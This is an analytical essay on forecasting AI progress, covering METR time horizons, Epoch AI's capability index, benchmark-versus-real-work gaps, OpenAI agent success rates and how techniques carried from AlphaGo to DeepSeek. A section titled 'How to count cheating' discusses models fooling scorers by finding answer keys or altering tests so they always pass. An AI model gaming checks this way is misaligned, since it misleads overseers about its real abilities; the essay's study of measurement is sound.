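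A pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best forecasts of the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index that Epoch AI built from mathematics benchmarks. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line from 2023 did best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under such limits. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

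This is better evidence of acceleration than a line drawn through the points that look steepest. It still slightly favors the winning curve, because Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models had done well when it chose the curves. Several curves that bend steadily upwards did almost as well as the pair of lines, so we can't tell from the data whether progress sped up once, to a new constant rate, or keeps speeding up. The difference hardly affects a forecast for the next six months but greatly affects one for five years.

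### Has progress sped up again since late 2025?

Companies' internal figures include models that outsiders haven't seen. OpenAI's own version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to figures in an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

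Anthropic's data show a much bigger change. METR spent eleven weeks at the company examining internal records and published a report on 5 November 2026, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. Progress on Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

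Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule this out. METR was more cautious, warning that the index may overstate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public version. A second acceleration at Anthropic is therefore likely but hard for outsiders to check, and OpenAI's figures only slightly support one across the industry.

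### A forecast from February 2025

The acceleration can also be tested by forecasting a model that wasn't part of the original trend. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, with a 50% horizon of about 60 minutes. It released Claude Opus 4.6 about 346 days later. A doubling time of 207 days, which is between METR's 196 days and a full seven months, gives a forecast for Opus 4.6 of

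60 minutes × 2^(346/207) ≈ 191 minutes, or 3.2 hours

METR measured about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, so the forecast was below the whole range. The table's interval for the 2019–2025 doubling time is 162 to 223 days, and any value in it gives a forecast between 2.9 and 4.4 hours, which is still too low.

Sonnet's 60 minutes comes from METR's January 2026 table. In March, METR made a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and Opus's 12 hours dates from after that correction. If the correction also lowered Sonnet's horizon by the full 20%, the forecast would fall to about 2.5 hours and its error would be larger.

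METR's original report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, though it based this on only six models. Starting from Sonnet's 60 minutes, that rate predicts between 4.8 and 14 hours for Opus 4.6. The measured 12 hours is inside that range, and the short recent trend gave a better forecast than the long one.

The old trend underestimated GPT-5.2 as well as Opus 4.6, predicting a horizon of about 2.6 hours for GPT-5.2 when the measured one was around 6. This makes it less likely that Opus 4.6 was just a lucky outlier, although its horizon was about twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released only two months earlier. It is therefore fairly certain that the old trend's predictions were too low, but not by how much. If we treat Sonnet's 60 minutes as exact, the growth from Sonnet to Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of 97 days, with a range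 of 57 to 144 days based on the interval for Opus.

In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the time horizon that AI systems would reach by the end of the year. The old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and her 20th percentile at 15 hours. By early March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. In May METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, which was already above her 20th percentile for December.

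### Exponential growth or an S-curve

Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argued in February 2026 that METR's data fitted a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, the latest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve reached its inflection point, halfway to its ceiling, on 6 June 2025. The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

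That comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, so the longest horizons dominate the result, and they fitted their curve to make those same errors small. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 20% error the same weight whether the horizon is short or long. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits therefore aren't directly comparable.

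Later models are a better test of the single S-curve. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's inflection point and had a horizon of about three hours, so a curve that fits it can hardly have a ceiling much above six hours. The low end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is just under six hours, but the horizon of Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. The curve therefore put the ceiling too low, as early fits usually do.

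Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the ability to reason at length. The first has its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. They prove that the product of several S-curves with staggered starts can look exponential until the last one levels off. On this view, reasoning models arrived in time to keep the trend steady, and progress will slow unless another advance follows.

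METR's November 2026 update, about five months after the second inflection point, still found exponential improvement on some tasks. That counts somewhat against the model, but it is too soon to rule the model out, because the second curve still had half its rise left in June. Whatever the date of the inflection point, if past growth came from a series of separate advances, extending the line assumes that more will arrive on schedule. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and didn't offer their curves as a forecast.

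### Is 50% success too low a bar?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, objects to METR's use of a 50% success rate. Nobody would employ an accountant who got half the accounts right, so a 50% horizon of 12 hours is a poor guide to what a model can do unsupervised.

The objection is right that the horizon is shorter when the bar is 80% success instead of 50%, but raising the bar doesn't necessarily change the trend. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about 11 times shorter than the 50% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If both double every 131 days, the 80% horizon will reach any given length about 15 months after the 50% horizon does. Witkin severely criticizes METR's method in *Against the METR graph* but agrees that the rate of improvement is similar at 80%.

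The ratio between the 50% and 80% time horizons can look different for individual models. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon while its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, which suggests that it had improved on long tasks without becoming more reliable on short ones. The difference could also be noise in the fitted slope. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* compared METR's usual method with one that gives every model the same slope (β). The shared slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, the ratio between the two horizons is the same for every model, so both have the same doubling time.

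The method can't measure very high reliability well. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which isn't a useful description of the model. At that level, a few faulty tasks can determine the result.

### Too few long tasks

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where its limit was. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact. He quotes METR's David Rein, who stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

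Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks are more often estimates than measurements. If the experts guess too high, the models that complete those tasks will seem to have longer horizons than they do. This affects the newest models most, so it could make steady progress look like acceleration. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that even the enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated.

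These problems make the exact pace in early 2026 very uncertain, but they do less to weaken the evidence of acceleration since 2024. Much of that evidence comes from models with horizons of minutes or a few hours, and the ECI, which doesn't use human times, shows a similar change. The longer tasks that METR added in November should reduce the uncertainty, although the longest take people weeks to complete, and timing several people on each task is expensive.

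### How to count cheating

A model might fool an automatic scoring program by finding the answer key or changing the test so that it always passes. METR then has to decide whether to count the attempt as a failure or a success, or leave it out.

This choice can matter a great deal because the success rate falls so slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose a model with the same β as Opus 4.5 honestly completes 50% of its attempts at five-hour tasks and cheats the scorer on another 10%. If counting the cheating as success raises its odds of success by the same factor at every task length, its horizon doubles to ten hours. Counting one attempt in ten differently can therefore move the model by the equivalent of several months of progress on the chart.

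If every model cheated equally often, counting cheating as success or as failure would shift the whole trend line but leave the doubling time unchanged. The trend becomes unreliable when newer models cheat more often than older ones, or hide it better. Counting cheating as success then makes progress look faster, while counting it as failure may hide real ability, since some of those models could have done the task honestly. Changing the rule partway through the series would be worse, because it would create a jump unrelated to ability.

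### Order and distance

A scale can rank models correctly without showing how far apart they are. Chess progress, for instance, looks linear in Elo points but exponential in the odds of winning. Any claim about pace depends on the distances between scores, and those distances depend partly on the formula used to build the scale.

The ECI's assumption that scores follow a particular S-curve could cause this problem, since a different curve might spread out the best models more than the others. The choice of zero and unit doesn't cause it, because shifting or stretching the whole scale leaves the ratio between two rates of progress unchanged. The choice of curve would matter less if several scales built in different ways showed the same acceleration. Three of Epoch AI's four measures did show it, but two of those three use the same kind of formula.

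The time horizon has a more meaningful unit, because an hour of human work means something outside the model. But equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Drew Nguyen and William Fithian) estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily for shorter and longer tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

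If Nguyen and Fithian are right about how difficulty varies with task length, METR's chart understates how much progress has accelerated. The horizon rose tenfold in 21 months, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, mostly across a range where longer tasks were barely harder. It then rose 18-fold in the next 14 months, to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, across a range where extra length did make tasks harder. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they caution that each extension to longer tasks needs its own check.

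Witkin objects that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample, drawn from the researchers' own peers. If these people took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the bias grew with task length, for example because the people timed were especially slow on long tasks in unfamiliar code.

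### Missing data on compute

Even a perfectly measured trend over time would not show what happens if companies stop increasing their training compute. Answering that requires models for which researchers know both the compute and the horizon. In an audit of 62 systems, with data up to 12 August 2026, Costa found estimates of training compute for 43 and METR horizons for 26, but both for only seven.

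Which data are missing depends on what companies choose to release. METR had measured only closed models in the sample, and 19 of the 27 closed models have no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. All 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, have compute estimates but no time horizons. Companies have become more secretive over time, so a line through the seven systems with both figures would describe an unusual group of older models.

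Costa also found that METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his audit (73%). Repeated measurements with the same tasks and scoring rules can share the same errors, so 52 results from one programme are much weaker evidence than 52 from separate ones. The ECI reduces this problem because it uses other benchmarks, but it doesn't supply the missing compute figures. Both series can show that progress sped up while compute was growing quickly, but neither can show by itself how much progress would slow if compute stopped growing.

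## Do benchmark trends hold for real work?

METR's time horizons and most of the benchmarks behind the ECI measure performance on work that a computer can check. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from ordinary ones. None involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few limit the resources a solver can use, and very few punish a single mistake. Lee adds that real work can have unclear or changing goals, and that colleagues may disagree about whether it was done well. When METR introduced the time horizon in 2025, it noted that models couldn't reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant, and that the link between its trend and real-world impact was unclear.

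The benchmark trend could still be a good guide to ordinary work if AI performance improves at the same rate on both. A forecaster would then only need to know the size of the gap in performance. In 2026 OpenAI began to publish figures that allow a rough test of this.

### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) covers the tasks that its researchers give to coding agents. Between March and October, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

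These are estimates, because nobody scored the tasks by hand or timed a person doing them. OpenAI explained its method in an earlier report, also titled *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026). An AI agent judged from records of researchers' sessions whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If many of those were failures that a researcher abandoned without saying so, the published rates are too high. OpenAI updated the method for its November report, so the figures in the two reports may not be comparable.

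Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. The rates for answering questions and building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and the others come from OpenAI's report.

| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
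| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

When success rates differ this much between kinds of work, the overall rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and serving code, and agents' success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half, overall success rises from 36% to 52%. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of its gain.

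The change in what researchers delegate could also hide progress. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on. Grouping tasks by length corrects for some of this, but a three-hour task in October may be vaguer or harder than one in March. Giving old and new models the same saved set of real tasks would be a fairer comparison.

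### A gap of 33 or 41 times

In November 2026, the writer and technology investor Ramez Naam used these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that benchmark charts badly mislead people about AI's current abilities and future growth. He compared horizons at 80% success rather than 50%.

Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five additional ECI points. Naam used this pattern to estimate benchmark horizons for models METR hasn't measured. For real work, he estimated the length of task that agents inside each company complete successfully 80% of the time. His estimate for OpenAI was about 16 minutes, after he raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google was about nine minutes, based on a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

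The benchmark estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real horizon, and six hours for Google, 41 times its real horizon. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the gap therefore depends on his conversion from the ECI, where an error of five points changes the estimate by a factor of two.

If the gap stays constant, it only delays the trend:

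delay = log₂(gap) × doubling time

A 33-fold gap is 5.0 doublings and a 41-fold gap is 5.4. At the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by about 18 or 19 months. That delay matters to anyone who expects to hand a day's work to an AI now, but it makes little difference to a forecast about the 2030s.

The two sides also count human time differently. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. He points out that this can't fully explain the 33-fold gap at OpenAI. But if the full tenfold difference applies, the remaining gap is only 3.3-fold, or about six months of progress.

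An 80% threshold also makes the horizon very sensitive to failures unrelated to the agent's ability. Suppose 15% of requests fail because the researcher asked for something impossible or a tool broke. The agent must then succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With the slope METR's data implied for Claude Opus 4.5, such failures would shorten the 80% horizon about tenfold, but the 50% horizon only 1.8-fold. Naam corrected for them and says that the uncertainty in his correction hardly affects his conclusions. Still, because a plausible failure rate can change the horizon tenfold, the 33 could easily be 15 or 60.

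### Is the gap growing?

A slower growth rate would be a much more serious problem for forecasters than a constant gap. Naam argues that growth has been slower, citing OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. His evidence comes from OpenAI alone, since Google's chart covers a single period.

Four months is a short time in which to see the difference. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI rose by 16.4 points a year. At five points per doubling, the predicted horizon would double about 1.1 times from June to October. Even if the real horizon hadn't grown at all, the gap between the two would have only slightly more than doubled.

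The longer period from March to October gives a rough check. The next table converts OpenAI's four published success rates into horizons using METR's logistic formula. It places the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. In the rows with separate slopes, success falls with task length at a different rate in each month. The rows with a shared slope use the average of the two slopes for both months.

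| Success rate | Slope | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Separate | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5.0 months |
| 50% | Shared | 37 minutes | 150 minutes | 3.5 months |
| 80% | Separate | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 80% | Shared | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

The same four success rates thus fit both growth as fast as METR's trend and growth about five times slower. Going from a 16-minute horizon to an eight-hour one would take nearly eight years if the horizon doubles every 19 months, but less than a year and a half if it doubles every 3.5 months.

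The separate slopes differ because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. Doubling a task's length cut the odds of success by 50% in March and by 37% in October. If that change is real, length now matters less and other causes of failure matter more, which supports Naam. The change could also come from noise or from differences in what researchers delegated. The 80% rows are especially uncertain because none of the four success rates is above 46%, so the formula has to extrapolate to much shorter tasks. A shared slope predicted held-out results better on METR's own tasks, but nobody has shown that it does so on OpenAI's.

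The evidence that a gap exists today is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is growing. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam's chart in reply to a critic who had extrapolated METR's horizons, the ECI and RE-Bench to very short timelines. The chart is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can delegate to AI today, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress.

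### Tasks that need judgement

The growth rate is even less certain for work that no program can score. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on measures concentrated on programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Companies have worked hard to train models on checkable tasks because reinforcement learning needs a signal of whether each attempt worked, and a task like choosing a research direction gives no such signal for months.

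METR tried to fill this gap in its November update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised, and welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations.

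These results are strong evidence that models with long horizons on software tasks can still be poor at related work. But forecasters can extrapolate almost nothing from them, because a count of zero useful designs, like a benchmark score of zero, doesn't show how close the models are to succeeding.

Interviews at OpenAI suggest that AI has begun to contribute to some research ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that pretraining researchers attributed every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas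 they named. The evidence is a handful of recollections, and it is hard to say afterwards who contributed what to a conversation.

Some real projects have results that can be measured without judgement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, so anyone can check an improvement by timing the training run. They have recorded 82 improvements since May 2024, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR used the project to estimate what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

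The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive* reports METR's estimate that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on the project's record of March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

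At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. That is far longer than Naam's 16 minutes, even though the speedrun is a real project that people had already optimised heavily. An agent working on the speedrun can try many ideas and keep those that prove faster when timed, whereas an agent that misunderstands a researcher's request may fail. The two figures measure different things, and METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain. But the contrast suggests that benchmark trends may carry over fairly well to real work with a clear measure of success, and much less well to other real work.

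### From more code to more software

Work can also pass an automatic check and still be unusable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, either for poor code quality or for breaking a project's conventions. If that rejection rate applied to tasks of every length, a model that always passed the tests would have a real success rate of 50%, so it would have no 80% horizon.

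Even when AI produces usable work, it might not save time, because somebody has to explain the task and check the result. METR tested this in a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and could use AI tools on a random selection of them. According to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, the tools made the developers 19% slower. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys about time saved.

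By the time of the models used in the trial, horizons on METR's benchmark had been growing exponentially for six years, and nothing in that trend indicated that the tools would slow these developers down. The trial doesn't show that later tools would do the same. In a February 2026 follow-up, quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower with coding agents*, METR wrote that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier. It called its new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change because of selection effects. If developers refuse to take part without AI, or hold back the tasks they would least like to do by hand, the experiment misses the cases where AI helps most.

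A simple calculation shows how the result could reverse. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. If the attempt fails, the person does the whole task. At OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, trying the agent first saves the person 12% of their time on average. At October's 46%, it saves 35%. If checking takes an hour and a half, trying the agent first loses time even at October's rate. So an agent can quickly become more useful while its success rate is still below half, provided that its mistakes take little time to find.

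OpenAI's researchers behave as if the agents are well past that point. By October, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months to keep the best coding agents. These researchers have the best models and a strong interest in their success, so other companies should probably expect less from agents.

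The effect can shrink again between the code and the finished product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

One explanation is that coding is only part of the work behind a release. If it takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, then

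overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

A rise of 180% means s = 2.8, and with f at 36% the formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.3, which matches the rise in releases. This is only an illustration, because 180% is the study's highest estimate and more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding. But even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. Coding ability could therefore double every few months for years with little effect on output, until AI also sped up the design, testing and review that make up the other 64% of the work.

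## Do the techniques behind successful systems carry over to their successors?

A scaling law describes how one training method performs at different sizes, but developers also change the design, the data and the training from one model to the next. Forecasters therefore need to know whether the next generation will still use today's successful techniques. Two families of systems have a long enough record to follow step by step.

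### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo (2016) had a policy network that suggested moves, a value network that estimated who was winning, and a tree search that used both to look ahead. DeepMind first trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it predicted their next move 57% of the time. The program then improved by playing against itself. To judge a position, the search averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a fast game played from that position to the end.

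AlphaGo Zero (2017) kept the search and the self-play. DeepMind dropped the human games, the rollouts and most of the hand-made features that had described the board to AlphaGo, and merged the two networks into one. The main addition was to use the search as a teacher. In each position, the search produces move probabilities π that are better than the network's own probabilities p, and the game eventually has a result z (1 for a win, −1 for a loss). Training minimises

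(z − v)² − Σ π · log p

where v is the network's prediction of the result. The first term improves its judgement of positions, and the second teaches it to imitate the search. A better network then makes the search stronger, which provides better moves to imitate. Starting from random play, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol within three days.

AlphaZero (2017) played Go, chess and shogi with almost the same program as its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind removed a trick that relied on the symmetry of the Go board and allowed for draws. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

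MuZero (2019) kept AlphaZero's network-guided search but was not given the rules of the game. It learned to predict what would follow each move, including any reward, and searched through those predictions. The same method could therefore learn 57 Atari video games, and it still matched AlphaZero at chess.

At every step DeepMind kept the network-guided search and removed something people had supplied. Anyone who noticed this in 2017 could have guessed the next two steps quite well. But they would probably have been wrong about where general AI systems would come from, because those systems learn by predicting text that people wrote and, as far as outsiders know, rarely use tree search.

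### From the transformer to ChatGPT

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a program for translation. The best translation programs until then were recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep their memory of the text in a state of fixed size. A transformer looks back at the tokens directly:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Every token has a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of Q, K and V. QKᵀ contains scores for how relevant each token is to each other token, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores from getting too large. The softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1, and each token receives the weighted average of the values. Recurrent networks had already used attention for three years. The transformer kept attention and dropped the recurrence, so chips could process all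 the tokens of a training text at once.

OpenAI's GPT (2018) kept only the half of the transformer that generates text. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token, then trained it further for each task. GPT-2 (2019) dropped the separate training for each task, and GPT-3 (2020) could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. The three models had nearly the same design but grew from 117 million parameters to 1.5 billion and then 175 billion. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* notes how similar DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 are in structure to GPT-2, which came out five to six years earlier.

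The next addition came from a different field. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in InstructGPT (2022). People compared pairs of answers, and a reward model learned to give the preferred answer a higher score r by minimising

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

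where σ is the logistic function. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to write answers with high scores. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT followed in November 2022.

### Reasoning models and agents

In January 2022, researchers at Google found that a model could solve many more problems if its prompt included examples worked out step by step, a technique they called chain-of-thought prompting. It raised PaLM's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%, with no change to the model.

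With o1, previewed in September 2024, OpenAI turned chain of thought from a prompting technique into a training method, using reinforcement learning to strengthen the chains of thought that led to good answers. On a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI kept its method secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

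For each problem, DeepSeek's model writes a group of answers, and a program checks them. The training signal for an answer with reward r is

(r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and that right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a signal of +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. An experimental version called R1-Zero, trained with this method alone, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same competition.

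Only some of AlphaGo's techniques carried over to DeepSeek's language models. R1-Zero, like AlphaGo Zero, learned from results without human examples to imitate. But its output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added a small set of readable examples when training the final R1. DeepSeek also tried an AlphaGo-style tree search but couldn't make it work at scale, partly because text offers far more possible continuations than a board game.

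The agents of 2026 build on the same recipe. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, first on example answers and then with R1's form of reinforcement learning. A single model then learns to match the probabilities that the specialists give to each token of its own answers. For training agents, *GLM-5* (2026) reports replacing its predecessor's method with asynchronous reinforcement learning, which lets a model learn continuously from long tasks. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) adds a system that splits a task among agents working in parallel.

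Developers adopt some techniques and drop them within a few months. DeepSeek trained its V4 models to predict several tokens ahead, exactly as it had trained V3, and alternated two kinds of compressed attention in them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes leaving multi-token prediction out of the main training run and using only one kind of compressed attention. In the later training stages, DeepSeek kept the algorithms the same and made all its substantive changes to the data and tasks. A forecaster who follows only named techniques would miss that kind of progress.

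### How long techniques took to reach leading models

The table covers twelve techniques known to be used in at least some current leading systems. A leading system here means one of the strongest general models of its time, or one of the strongest that anyone could download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their designs, so the recent rows rely on open models.

| Technique | First published | First leading system | Lag in years |
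|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 2018 (GPT) | 1 |
| Learning from human preferences | 2017 | 2022 (InstructGPT) | 5 |
| Sparse mixture of experts (each token uses a few of many sub-networks) | 2017 | 2021 (GLaM) | 4 |
| RMSNorm (a simpler way to keep signals in range) | 2019 | 2021 (Gopher) | 2 |
| SwiGLU (a gate inside each layer) | 2020 | 2022 (PaLM) | 2 |
| Linear attention (memory of fixed size) | 2020 | 2025 (MiniMax-01) | 5 |
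| Rotary position embeddings (a way to encode word order) | 2021 | 2022 (PaLM) | 1 |
| Training on a model's own successful reasoning | 2022 | 2024 (o1) | 2 |
| Grouped-query attention (a smaller memory for past tokens) | 2023 | 2023 (Llama 2) | 0 |
| R1's group-based reinforcement learning | 2024 | 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) | 1 |
| Muon (an optimiser) | 2024 | 2025 (Kimi K2) | 1 |
| Hyper-connections (extra channels between layers) | 2024 | 2026 (DeepSeek-V4) | 2 |

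The median lag between a technique's publication and its adoption is two years. Techniques published in 2020 or earlier took 3.2 years on average and later ones took 1.2, but this doesn't show that adoption has become faster. A technique published in 2024 can't yet have a lag of more than two years, and those that will take five years to be adopted aren't in the table yet.

The dates are also partly a matter of judgement. Researchers proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, and counting from then would make that lag 30 years. Developers sometimes drop a technique after adopting it. Google followed GLaM with PaLM, which didn't use a mixture of experts, and MiniMax returned to ordinary attention in its M2 model.

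By the end of 2020, researchers had published six of the twelve techniques, but only the transformer was in a leading system. An observer then could reasonably have inferred that the next leading models would be larger transformers trained on text. Picking out the other five techniques would have been much harder, because dozens of other candidates looked just as promising.

By the end of 2023, researchers had published nine of the twelve techniques, and seven were in use. Someone who assumed that developers would keep using the existing techniques would have been right about all seven, but could still have missed reasoning models, which brought one of the largest jumps in ability of the following years. Researchers had already published work on training models on successful reasoning, but nothing about its use in leading models showed how much it would achieve. Knowing most of the techniques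 behind a future system is therefore not enough to predict what it can do.

### Most proposed improvements don't transfer

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in one code base and compared each with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters. They used the same training settings throughout and kept either the parameter count or the amount of computation roughly equal. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference or made the model worse, although their inventors had reported gains.

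To check that they had built the changes correctly, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was right. They also tested whether a change might need its own settings by trying 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two improved on its first result, and the better one reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.27, still worse than the standard model's 2.18. Narang and colleagues concluded that gains often depend on details of the original code and task.

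The changes that did help were mostly small, slower to run, or developed in the same code base. SwiGLU reduced the final loss by 2.7%, from 1.838 to 1.789. Under Kaplan's scaling law, ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11%, so achieving the same 2.7% reduction through compute alone would take roughly 1.7 times as much.

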